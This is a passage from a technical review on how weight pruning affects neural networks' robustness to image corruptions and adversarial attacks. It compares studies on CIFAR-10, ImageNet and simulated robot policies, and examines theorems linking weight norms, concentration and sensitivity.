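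To find out which clean images pruning affects, Hooker and colleagues trained 30 dense and 30 pruned networks at each sparsity and compared the most common answer in each group. At 90% sparsity, these answers differed on about 10% of the ImageNet test images. Dense networks got only 39.8% of those images right, compared with 81.2% of the rest. Volunteers who inspected a sample found that the affected images were more likely than the others to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%) or to show several objects (59% against 40%). Blurred or otherwise degraded photographs were no more common among them (13.7% against 14.4%), so poor image quality doesn't seem to make ordinary test photographs sensitive to pruning.

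### Prune potential

Liebenwein and colleagues asked how much they could prune a network before it fell behind its parent. Let $E_D(s)$ be the network's error rate on data $D$ after pruning to sparsity $s$. The prune potential is the highest sparsity at which the error is at most $\delta$ above the parent's:

$$P(D) = \max\{\, s : E_D(s) - E_D(0) \le \delta \,\}.$$

They set $\delta$ to half a percentage point. They pruned in rounds and repeated the full original training schedule after each round, which is close to learning rate rewinding. For corrupted data, they used the middle severity level, calculated the prune potential separately for each corruption and averaged the results. The table gives prune potentials in percent for networks pruned by removing the smallest individual weights.

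| Network and data | Clean images | Average over corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 66.7 | 0.0 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet22, CIFAR-10 | 79.8 | 76.0 | 24.9 |
| WRN16-8, CIFAR-10 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 85.8 | 63.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 81.6 | 76.8 | 0.0 |

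VGG16 needs only 2% of its weights on clean images (a potential of 98.0%) but about 19% on average on corrupted images (80.9%), nearly ten times as many. The potential of WRN16-8, a wide and shallow ResNet, hardly changes. For most of the other networks, the lowest potential on any corruption is zero, so even light pruning lowered accuracy by more than half a point on at least one corruption. For ResNet20, the potential was at or near zero for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, the three corruptions that hurt the networks of Hooker and colleagues most.

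Prune potential can exaggerate small differences because it depends on whether a loss in accuracy crosses a threshold. If a pruned network is 0.6 points worse than its parent on foggy images at every sparsity up to 90%, its potential is zero, but if it is 0.4 points worse, its potential is 90%. Differences this small can be due to chance, even on 10,000 images. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments three times and tried values of $\delta$ from 0 to 5 points on ResNet20. The potential still varied widely between corruptions, so the choice of threshold isn't the only cause.

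They also measured the size of the loss directly. Their second measure, the difference in excess error, is the amount by which corruption raises the pruned network's error, minus the amount by which it raises the parent's:

$$\big[E_{\text{corrupted}}(s) - E_{\text{clean}}(s)\big] - \big[E_{\text{corrupted}}(0) - E_{\text{clean}}(0)\big].$$

Like relative corruption error, this measure subtracts the errors a network makes on clean images. For ResNet20, it grew with sparsity and reached a little over 2 points after weight pruning and 3 points after filter pruning. For WRN16-8 and ResNet101, it showed little relation to sparsity. A loss of 2 or 3 points matters, but it is much less dramatic than a prune potential that falls to zero.

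### Retraining on corrupted images

Liebenwein and colleagues then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with corruptions in the training data. They gave each training image one of eight corruptions or none, chosen at random, both when training the parent and when retraining the pruned network. They tested on corruptions left out of training.

With single-weight pruning, training on corrupted images restored most of the lost potential. The average potential over unseen corruptions was 84.7% for ResNet20 (66.7% without corrupted training images), 93.2% for ResNet110 (77.9%) and 97.0% for VGG16 (80.9%). The two sets of averages cover different corruptions, so the improvements are approximate. The worst case also improved, from zero to 72.6% for ResNet20 and from zero to 96.8% for VGG16.

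Filter pruning gave mixed results. The average potential rose from 68.5% to 81.7% for ResNet110, but fell from 66.3% to 41.5% for VGG16 and from 58.2% to 20.0% for DenseNet22. A lower potential doesn't mean the pruned network became less accurate on corrupted images. The parent also trained on corrupted images, so the pruned network had to match a better parent, and learning to handle many kinds of image may use otherwise spare capacity.

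The unseen corruptions also resembled the ones in training. For example, networks trained on shot and impulse noise were tested on Gaussian noise. Liebenwein and colleagues acknowledged this and expected larger losses on very different corruptions. They advised against any pruning when the data may change unexpectedly, and recommended full pruning only when engineers can account for all such changes in training.

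### Pruned networks that beat their parents

Diffenderfer and colleagues argued that earlier studies had found harm because they used unsuitable pruning methods or networks with too little spare capacity. They compared six recipes on CIFAR-10, all of which remove single weights:

- **Fine-tuning** prunes once after 160 epochs of training, then trains for 40 more at a small learning rate.
- **Gradual pruning** removes weights during training, as Hooker and colleagues did.
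- **Weight rewinding and learning rate rewinding** remove a fifth of the remaining weights per round and repeat nearly the whole training schedule each time.
- **Edge-popup and biprop** never train the weights. They start from a random network and learn which weights to keep. Biprop also reduces every weight to one of two values.

The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. Corrupted accuracy is the average over the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. AugMix is a training method that applies random combinations of image operations to each training image and blends the result with the original. It leaves out operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

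| Recipe | Clean, 90% sparsity | Corrupted, 90% | Corrupted, 95% | Corrupted with AugMix, 90% | Corrupted with AugMix, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 95.1 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Gradual pruning | 94.0 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Weight rewinding | 95.2 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Learning rate rewinding | 95.6 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
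| Edge-popup | 94.1 | 76.0 | 73.4 | 87.9 | 85.7 |
| Biprop | 93.6 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 87.1 | 84.7 |

The two rewinding recipes matched or beat the dense network in every column, while fine-tuning and gradual pruning always trailed it. Edge-popup and biprop beat it only at 90% sparsity without AugMix. The table shows the versions of these two recipes that choose weights across the whole network. Versions that prune each layer equally did better with AugMix but still trailed the dense network. Edge-popup and biprop gave larger gains on some of the other networks in the study, but for ResNet-18 the evidence that pruning can improve robustness comes mainly from rewinding.

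AugMix raised the dense network's accuracy on corrupted images by 15.5 points, whereas the best pruning recipe raised it by 2.4. AugMix also reduced the advantage of learning rate rewinding at 90% sparsity from 2.4 points to 0.6. A study that used AugMix only for the pruned network would find a large benefit that came almost entirely from AugMix.

Diffenderfer and colleagues also proposed a theoretical reason to expect compact robust networks. They relied on an existing theorem that a large enough network with random two-valued weights very probably contains a subnetwork that closely approximates a given trained network. That subnetwork would share the trained network's robustness. But the random network in the theorem is twice as deep as the trained one and much wider, so the theorem doesn't show that a network of the original size contains a robust subnetwork.

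### Rounds of pruning and hours of training

To find out why rewinding works, Diffenderfer and colleagues started from fine-tuning and changed one thing at a time, always ending at 95% sparsity. With a longer fine-tuning period, accuracy on corrupted images was 70.9%. Resetting the learning rate at the start of that period raised it to 72.6%. Pruning in four or more rounds instead of one raised it to at least 75%. They concluded that the combination of rewinding and several rounds matters most.

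This experiment doesn't separate the effect of more pruning rounds from the effect of longer training, because each round adds nearly a full training schedule. With schedules of 160 epochs that rewind to epoch 12, a network that goes through $n$ rounds trains for $160(n+1) - 12n$ epochs in total. That is 308 epochs for one round, 752 for four and 2,084 for the thirteen rounds that reach 95% sparsity, compared with 160 for the dense baseline. Jin and colleagues found that extra training alone could explain much of pruning's benefit on clean images, and the same could be true on corrupted images.

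The networks also differed in architecture. The rewinding runs used the standard ResNet-18, while the dense baseline and the other recipes used a variant that arranges the operations in each block differently. Diffenderfer and colleagues chose the variant because it gave better accuracy and robustness, so the comparison may have favored the baseline and underestimated the gain from rewinding. Still, because the architectures differ, the 2-point difference isn't purely an effect of pruning.

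### Comparing the three studies

| | Hooker and colleagues | Liebenwein and colleagues | Diffenderfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
| What they removed | single weights | single weights or filters | single weights |
| Retraining | none after the normal schedule | full schedule after every round | from none to 13 nearly full schedules |
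| Data augmentation | ordinary | ordinary, then eight corruptions | ordinary, AugMix or Gaussian noise |
| Sparsity | 10% to 90% | up to about 98% | 50% to 95% |
| Main measure | relative change for each corruption | prune potential | average accuracy over 15 corruptions |

The pruning recipe is the best-tested explanation for the conflict. On the same data and at the same sparsity, Diffenderfer and colleagues found losses with fine-tuning and gains with learning rate rewinding. But the recipe can't explain everything. After gradual pruning to 90%, the ImageNet network of Hooker and colleagues lost 7.3 points on corrupted images, while the CIFAR-10 network of Diffenderfer and colleagues lost only 0.8. Liebenwein and colleagues also found losses, even though their recipe was close to learning rate rewinding, the best one in Diffenderfer and colleagues' comparison.

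Spare capacity could account for both of these results, because a network of a given size has less to spare on ImageNet's 1,000 classes than on CIFAR-10's ten. Diffenderfer and colleagues pointed out that Liebenwein and colleagues' smaller networks suffered more, and the stability of WRN16-8 fits this account. VGG16 fits it less well, because its potential fell by 17 points even though it, like WRN16-8, has more than ten million parameters. Liebenwein and colleagues suggested that width may help a network absorb noise. Diffenderfer and colleagues tested width by running the same recipes on a ResNet-18 with twice the usual width. At 95% sparsity without AugMix, edge-popup trailed the dense network on corrupted images by 0.3 points at the usual width, but beat the equally wide dense network by 1.3 points at double width. Biprop went from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.4. At 90% sparsity,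 doubling the width changed the gains of both recipes by less than half a point, so extra capacity seems to matter most when pruning is heavy. The comparison left out fine-tuning and gradual pruning, so it doesn't show whether more width would prevent the losses that those recipes cause.

The evidence on task difficulty is weaker. Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the wide network on both CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, but their CIFAR-100 results are for groups of two to six pruned networks whose predictions are combined. Six networks pruned to 95% with learning rate rewinding beat a single dense network trained with AugMix by more than 3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and by more than 5 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The harder task didn't reduce the benefit, but combining networks usually raises accuracy by itself, so these results don't show how a single pruned network would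 do.

The measures also lead to different conclusions from the same results. With AugMix, learning rate rewinding at 80% sparsity raised ResNet-18's average corrupted accuracy from 89.2% to 89.8%. It improved accuracy on 13 of the 15 corruptions, but lowered it by 3.2 points on Gaussian noise (81.7% to 78.5%) and by 0.9 points on shot noise. At 90% and 95% sparsity, the network was still 2.5 points less accurate than its parent on Gaussian noise. With Liebenwein and colleagues' half-point margin, the network's prune potential for Gaussian noise would therefore be below 80%, even though Diffenderfer and colleagues could correctly report that it was more accurate than its parent on average across the corruptions.

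Noise is a weak point in all three studies, including the one that found pruning helpful. Diffenderfer and colleagues also tested an eight-layer network on images with added single-frequency patterns, ranging from broad waves to fine stripes. At 80% sparsity, fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised the error by about 10 points at some frequencies. Rewinding lowered it slightly or moderately across much of the range, and edge-popup and biprop lowered it by up to 50 points at some frequencies. The effect of pruning therefore depends on both the pruning method and the kind of disturbance, and an average over 15 corruptions depends partly on how many of them are noise.

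### Evidence since 2021

Researchers still can't fully explain why some pruning techniques help robustness and others harm it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) called the reason unclear in *Understanding Robustness Lottery* and built a tool to compare how pruned networks represent images internally.

*Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, December 2025) reports mostly favorable results. The researchers took three image networks pretrained on ImageNet, adapted them to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and removed half their weights. They measured each network's corruption error relative to that of the original network, which was set at 100%, so lower scores are better. The pruned networks averaged 88.0% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on CIFAR-100.

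However, clean accuracy also rose, from 85.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10. Clean error therefore fell by about a fifth, while corruption error fell by 12%. The pruned networks had become better classifiers in general, and their advantage was smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones. Extra training is a likely reason, since the pruned networks went through another round of fine-tuning after the originals had finished. The originals also had room to improve, as the original ResNet-50 reached 88% on clean CIFAR-10 images, while the dense ResNet-50 of Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 95.1%. MobileNetV2 was the exception among the three. After pruning, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% to 88.9% and its corruption error rose to 105.1%, so its corrupted accuracy also moved in the same direction as its clean accuracy.

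Keeping a network sparse throughout training avoids the problem of extra retraining. *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) tested three algorithms that do this while changing which connections the network uses, much as FlyingBird does in adversarial training. At sparsities of 10% to 50%, these networks could consistently beat dense ones on corrupted images and videos without using more resources, so longer training is unlikely to explain the gain. But a network at 50% sparsity keeps five times as many weights as one at 90%, so the result doesn't contradict the losses Hooker and colleagues found from heavy pruning.

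How a method trains the remaining weights can also affect robustness. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a method that looks for sparse networks whose loss changes little when the weights shift slightly. On CIFAR-10-C and under PGD attacks, its networks were more accurate than networks pruned with ADMM. This comparison supports the view that the training method matters, but it doesn't show whether either pruning method improves on a dense network.

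### The same augmentation for both networks, and a result for each corruption

Researchers comparing dense and pruned networks on corrupted images should match data augmentation as well as training time and architecture. They should also keep the test corruptions, and similar ones, out of the training data. A network trained on images with Gaussian noise has an advantage on all three kinds of noise in CIFAR-10-C, so its average score is weak evidence of how it would handle a corruption it has never seen.

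The report should give clean accuracy and accuracy on every corruption, in points, at several sparsities. In the AugMix experiment, the average alone would hide the loss on Gaussian noise, and the worst case alone would hide the gains on 13 other corruptions. Each accuracy should be reported with its spread across repeated training runs, since many of the differences are under a point.

To settle the conflict between the three studies, researchers would need to run gradual pruning and learning rate rewinding on the same ImageNet network, and train a dense copy for the same length of time as each pruned one. If rewinding still beat its dense copy on ImageNet-C at 90% sparsity, Hooker and colleagues' recipe would explain the losses they found. If both recipes lost accuracy, the harder task would be the likelier cause.

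## Weight scale and concentration: two theorems that seem to disagree

Two 2025 papers study pruning and robustness through both proofs and experiments, and their main claims seem to contradict each other. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* proves that deleting weights never worsens a certified bound on the damage an attacker can do. Barsbey and colleagues derive a bound on vulnerability that grows as a network's weights become concentrated in a few neurons or directions. This concentration is what makes a network easy to prune. Both proofs hold, but they bound different quantities and apply to different kinds of pruning.

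### How far a layer can stretch a change

Both proofs limit how far a small change to the input can move a network's output. If a change of size $\epsilon$ never moves the output by more than $L\epsilon$, then $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the network, and a smaller $L$ means a less sensitive network. One way to find such an $L$ is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch a change. For a layer with weight matrix $W$, this maximum is the operator norm, and it depends on how one measures size:

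- Under $L_2$, it is the spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, which is the largest singular value of the matrix. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.
- Under $L_\infty$, it is the largest absolute row sum, $\|W\|_\infty = \max_i \sum_j |W_{ij}|$.

The overall scale of the weights is a separate quantity. Researchers usually measure it with the Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$, which is never smaller than the spectral norm.

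### The reinforcement-learning theorem

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* concerns policies, networks that take in a robot's sensor readings and choose an action. The attacker alters the readings but not the robot's real position. The theorem limits the loss in value, which is the total reward the policy can expect from a given state onward, with later rewards counting for less. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_n$ and activations that can't magnify a change, such as ReLU,

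$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\big] \le \alpha\, c\, \epsilon \prod_{l=1}^{n} \min\Big\{\|W_l\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W_l\|_1 \|W_l\|_\infty}\Big\}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$ without an attack, $\tilde{V}(s)$ is its value under the strongest attack within the budget $\epsilon$, and $\|W_l\|_1$ is the largest absolute column sum. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the size of the rewards, and $c$ depends on how randomly the policy acts. The proof covers policies that pick from a fixed list of actions and policies that add random noise of a fixed size to their actions.

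The proof uses the quantity in braces because setting a weight to zero never increases it, since it is built only from squares and absolute values. The spectral norm is never larger than this quantity and would give a tighter bound, but it can increase when a weight is set to zero, because that weight may have been cancelling another of the opposite sign.

The guarantee applies to deleting weights and leaving the rest unchanged. The paper acknowledges that further training can enlarge the remaining weights and raise the bound again. It also derives a tighter bound from the network's behavior near each state, which pruning doesn't necessarily lower.

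The bound is too loose to be useful for the robots in the paper's experiments. In those experiments, each reward counts 1% less than the one a step earlier, and the noise in the actions has a standard deviation of 0.1. This makes $\alpha$ about 19,800 times the largest possible reward, $R_{\max}$, and $c$ about 4. At a budget of 0.075, the right-hand side is about $5{,}900\,R_{\max}$ times the product of the norms. But an attack can't lower a policy's value by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, because value lies between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $100\,R_{\max}$. The bound is informative only if the product of the norms is below about 0.03, which would require a network that hardly reacts to its input. Lowering the bound from $6{,}000\,R_{\max}$ to $5{,}000\,R_{\max}$ by pruning adds no guarantee, because both values are far above the largest possible loss.

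### One small matrix, pruned and rescaled

A layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), shows how the norms can move in different directions. The table shows the effect of deleting either the −1 or the whole second row, and then of multiplying the remaining weights by a constant to restore the original Frobenius norm. The last column is the quantity in braces in the theorem.

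| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Largest row sum | Theorem's quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 deleted | 1.73 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| −1 deleted, rescaled | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| second row deleted | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| second row deleted, rescaled | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

The original matrix stretches every change by the same factor, 1.41. Without the −1, it stretches changes in one direction by 1.62 and in the perpendicular direction by only 0.62. The layer now has fewer weights and a smaller Frobenius norm, but an $L_2$ attacker can choose the direction, so its worst-case sensitivity has risen from 1.41 to 1.62. The theorem's quantity falls from 2 to 1.73, so the certified bound improves even though the sensitivity it is supposed to limit has increased.

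Deleting the −1 leaves the $L_\infty$ operator norm unchanged, since the largest absolute row sum stays at 2. Rescaling then raises both operator norms above their starting values. Retraining can have a similar effect if the surviving weights grow to compensate. So whether pruning made this layer more sensitive depends on the norm and on whether the comparison holds the weight scale fixed.

Deleting a whole row or column cannot raise the spectral norm, because it only discards part of the output or input. But after rescaling, the matrix with one row left has a spectral norm of 2, the largest possible for a Frobenius norm of 2, because all of its weight acts in a single direction.

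### Splitting the norm into concentration and scale

Barsbey and colleagues made this distinction general. Suppose the $k$ largest singular values of an $h \times h$ matrix make up all but a share $\eta$ of their total, and the $k$-th largest is $(1-\beta)$ times the largest. Then

$$\|W\|_2 \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1-\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}}_{\text{concentration}} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{\|W\|_F}_{\text{scale}}.$$

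The concentration term grows when fewer singular values dominate (a smaller $k$) or when the dominant ones are more unequal (a larger $\beta$). Multiplying every weight by a constant changes only the scale term.

Setting $k = 1$ for the matrix above makes $\beta$ zero. The original matrix has two equal singular values, so $\eta$ is 0.5 and the concentration term is 0.71. After the −1 is pruned, the larger singular value makes up 72% of the total, and the concentration term is 1.02. Pruning therefore raised the concentration term by 45% and lowered scale by 13%, so the upper bound rose from 1.41 to 1.77. Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which is 1.59 for the pruned matrix. This is above the original spectral norm of 1.41, so pruning increased the spectral norm itself as well as the upper bound.

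Their $L_\infty$ bound uses the rows of the weight matrix, each holding one neuron's incoming weights, instead of its singular values. The bound grows when a few rows dominate the matrix, but one of its terms shrinks when the weights within each row are concentrated in a few entries. For example, a row of 100 weights of 0.1 and a row with a single weight of 1 have the same sum of squares, but the sums of their absolute values are 10 and 1. At a fixed scale, scattered sparsity can therefore make a layer less sensitive to $L_\infty$ attacks, while concentration in a few neurons makes it more sensitive.

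This removes most of the apparent contradiction. The reinforcement-learning theorem is about deleting weights from a fixed network, while Barsbey and colleagues' warning is about how the weights are distributed at a given scale. An experiment on a small MNIST network supports the distinction. A penalty on individual weights offset the harm from row sparsity under $L_\infty$ attacks, but did not do the same for networks with a few dominant singular values under $L_2$ attacks.

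To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layer bounds together and add a correction for how well consecutive layers line up. If the first layer greatly stretches one direction but the next layer ignores that direction, the stretching does no harm. Their proof assumes fully connected layers of equal width with ReLU activations and no bias terms. For a classifier with two classes and the logistic loss, they then show that

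$$\text{loss under attack} \le \text{clean loss} + \epsilon\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|,$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the combined bound and $C$ holds the weights of the last layer. This limits the robustness gap in loss.

They tested this bound on MNIST networks that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and differed in the rank of their weight matrices. The bound was about ten times the measured gap, but the two had a correlation of 0.947. The bound is therefore useful for ranking these networks, even though it is a poor estimate of how much damage an attack does to any one of them.

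### Experiments that hold the weight scale fixed

Weight scale is a confound in these experiments because training penalties that make a network compressible usually shrink its weights too. Group lasso, a common choice, penalizes the sum of the row sizes, which pushes whole rows toward zero. When Barsbey and colleagues used it on a ResNet18, robustness rose slightly at very low penalty strengths, then fell as the penalty grew stronger. Their explanation is that smaller weights helped at first, but the harm from concentration later outweighed that benefit. Researchers who tried only a weak penalty could have credited sparsity with an improvement that came from smaller weights.

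To remove the confound, they reset each layer of the fully connected networks to a fixed Frobenius norm after every training step. For larger networks, they instead used ordinary weight decay and a version of group lasso that ignores scale. Their main attack was AutoPGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack. For networks trained on clean images, they cut the attack budgets to a quarter of their usual size, or 2/255 under $L_\infty$, to avoid a floor effect.

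With weight scale fixed, robustness fell as compressibility rose. In a one-layer MNIST network, penalizing the sum of the singular values, which pushes a matrix toward low rank, sharply reduced robust accuracy, and the attacks lined up with the few directions that the layer stretched most. On CIFAR-10, encouraging row sparsity and forcing layers to have low rank each made a larger fully connected network less robust. ResNet18, VGG16 and WideResNet-101-2 showed the same overall trend, although row sparsity at first raised robustness slightly in the two ResNets. FGSM, a random-search attack and AutoAttack gave the same pattern for ResNet18 as AutoPGD did.

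The most precise published numbers come from two transformers, a more recent type of image network. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN, both pretrained on ImageNet, using increasingly strong penalties that encourage row sparsity. The table gives accuracy in percent and the robustness ratio.

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, robust | ViT, ratio | Swin, clean | Swin, robust | Swin, ratio |
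|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 0.42 | 88.9 | 38.4 | 0.43 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 0.40 | 88.7 | 35.7 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 0.25 | 88.0 | 32.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 0.14 | 88.1 | 15.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 0.13 | 87.5 | 8.3 | 0.10 |

Swin's robust accuracy fell by 30 points while its clean accuracy fell by only 1.4, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the loss of robustness. The model became less robust whether measured by robust accuracy, the gap or the ratio. A CLIP model, which matches images with text descriptions, showed the same trend when fine-tuned with a sparsity penalty on captioned photographs and tested on ImageNet.

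The effect also persisted under adversarial training at 8/255. It carried over when Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained only a new final layer for CIFAR-10.

One experiment varied weight scale and concentration separately. Setting the Frobenius norm to larger values made a fully connected network easier to attack one image at a time, but not with universal adversarial examples, which are single changes that each fool a network on many different images. Adding row sparsity at a fixed norm made the network vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This fits the theory, since an attacker can exploit the same few dominant directions on every image.

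### Before and after pruning

Most of these experiments used unpruned networks. Barsbey and colleagues chose this design so that the choice of pruning method couldn't affect the comparison. Their main results therefore show the effects of training that makes a network easy to prune, not the effects of pruning itself.

In a separate test of pruning, they adversarially trained two ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with a penalty that made it compressible, and then removed filters from both. Before pruning, the ordinary network was more accurate on clean and attacked images. As they removed more filters, its accuracy collapsed, while the compressible network kept considerably more of its accuracy on both kinds of images and became the more accurate of the two.

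The compressible network was less robust than the ordinary one before pruning but more robust after heavy pruning, so studies could reach opposite conclusions depending on when they compared the two. However, it never became as robust as the ordinary network had been before pruning, so it is the better choice only if the network has to be small. The experiments also included fine-tuning after pruning, but it didn't remove this tension.

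Some pruning methods seem to limit the harm without aiming to. Barsbey and colleagues measured the $L_\infty$ operator norms of networks pruned with HARP and with grouped kernel pruning, which rearranges filters into groups before removing parts of them. Both methods kept the norms lower than simpler pruning did. The HARP comparison is weak evidence, because HARP uses adversarial training and the baseline did not. Grouped kernel pruning uses no adversarial training, so its lower norms must have another cause, probably how it restructures the filters.

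Row sparsity also reduced robustness to $L_2$ attacks in their tests, which counts against the apparent $L_2$ benefit of filter pruning that Merkle and colleagues measured with a badly tuned attack. However, the row-sparsity tests used networks that had been made compressible, whereas Merkle and colleagues removed filters.

### Pruned policies on three simulated robots

The experiments in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* don't quite match its theorem either. The study pruned policies gradually during training, starting a quarter of the way through, so the surviving weights kept changing. It used three simulated robots, trained each policy five times, and altered the sensor readings with four kinds of attack. It measured each policy's return, the total reward the robot collects, relative to that of an unpruned policy also trained to resist attacks.

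The study defines each robot's "sweet spot" as the sparsity with the best average of clean and attacked returns. The table gives the results for removing the smallest weights, where 1.00 is the unpruned policy.

| Robot | Sweet spot | Clean return | Average return under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper (one leg) | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| walker2d (two legs) | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| halfcheetah (two legs, running) | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

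Performance under attack rose by about a quarter on hopper and halfcheetah, while clean performance barely changed. Walker2d gained more without an attack than with one, so pruning seems to have improved its policy in general rather than making it specifically more robust.

In the text, the best sparsities are 30–50% for hopper and walker2d and 50–70% for halfcheetah, and walker2d's robustness collapses past 50%. In the table, however, walker2d's best sparsity is 70%. Both show that tolerance for pruning varies between robots, but they disagree on how much each robot tolerates.

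The size of the gains is also uncertain. Choosing the best sparsity after seeing the results favors sparsities that did well by chance, and with five runs per policy, chance could matter a lot. Random pruning produced the largest average gain under attack on all three robots (1.33, 1.37 and 1.35), although the study calls it the least reliable method. Across four pruning methods on each robot, the worst run was below the unpruned baseline in seven of the twelve cases, and for one method on walker2d it reached only 0.22. Some shortfall is expected if the baseline is an average over runs, but these results don't support the paper's statement that the gains persist across runs.

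The gains were largest against attacks designed to change the policy's behavior as much as possible, and smaller and less consistent against an attack aimed at states with low expected reward. Either a real drop in the networks' overall sensitivity or the general regularizing effect of pruning during training could explain this, and the experiments don't separate the two.

### Ill-conditioned weights at high sparsity

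*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* offers an explanation for why robustness rises under moderate pruning and falls under heavy pruning. Its authors, Feng and colleagues, argue that sparsity helps at first by lowering the Lipschitz constant, but that very sparse matrices become ill-conditioned. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest:

$$\kappa(W) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}.$$

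Setting the −1 in the small matrix above to zero raises its condition number from 1 to 2.6. If pruning zeroes every entry in a row or column of a square matrix, the smallest singular value is zero and the condition number is infinite.

A large condition number doesn't by itself make a layer easy to attack. A layer that multiplies one input by 1 and another by 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000, but it never stretches a change at all. The paper's main theorem relates the two quantities by

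$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W),$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the lead for the correct class. For a single linear layer, which is the case the proof works through, $L$ is never more than $2\|W\|$. The left side is therefore at most 1, while the condition number is always at least 1. The inequality holds for every matrix, so it can't show that ill-conditioning causes the loss of robustness.

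The experiments are more informative. The method adds a training penalty on the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm. On a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.92% to 54.09% at 90% sparsity, and from 45.61% to 53.54% at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% sparsity lowered accuracy by 4.3 points without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

The penalty acts on weight scale, although the paper presents it as a constraint on the condition number. At each step it shrinks all of a layer's weights by the same proportion, which leaves the condition number unchanged. It could still change the condition number indirectly, by affecting the rest of training, and the paper does report lower condition numbers. But the gain is at least as good evidence that very sparse networks benefit from controlling weight scale as from controlling the condition number.

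The same paper reports that sparsity raised accuracy under PGD to 72.76%, but its main table gives 57.63% for the same architecture at the same 90% sparsity. The higher figure must come from a different setup, which makes the reported gain look even weaker.

### What a sensitivity bound says about robust accuracy

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy because it counts only inputs proven safe. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit because an attack can miss vulnerable inputs. Suppose a network has 20% certified accuracy, 45% true robust accuracy and 50% accuracy under the PGD attack, and pruning changes these to 30%, 40% and 42%. Certified accuracy has risen by ten points although the network has become easier to fool.

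Software that verifies a network's robustness has to account for every ReLU unit that an attacker might switch on or off, either by approximating the unit or by splitting the problem into cases. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) found that pruning eases both problems, which tightens the software's estimates. Some of the gain in certified robustness can therefore come from networks being easier to check rather than harder to attack.

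A classifier's robustness depends on the lead of the correct class as well as on sensitivity. In the guarantee that Guo and colleagues used, an attacker must change the input by at least that lead divided by the Lipschitz constant. If the lead is 2 and the constant is 4, every change smaller than 0.5 is safe. If pruning halves the constant to 2 but cuts the lead to 0.6, the safe distance falls to 0.3. In the extreme case, a network with all its weights deleted has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no attack can change its output.

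*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* accounts for this in a further theorem, which limits how far a pruned policy under attack can fall short of a reference policy:

$$\text{shortfall under attack} \le \text{clean shortfall of the parent} + \text{loss from pruning} + \text{robustness gap}.$$

Pruning is guaranteed to lower only the bound on the robustness gap. The loss from pruning has a separate bound that depends on the size of the deleted weights and how sensitive the policy is to losing them, so the paper's title is true of only one term in the sum. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) bounds how far a pruned controller's output can stray from the original's, which is closer to the loss from pruning. That bound grows with the spectral norm of the change in each layer, so pruning more can worsen it while improving the bound on the robustness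 gap.

### Matching the weight scale during training

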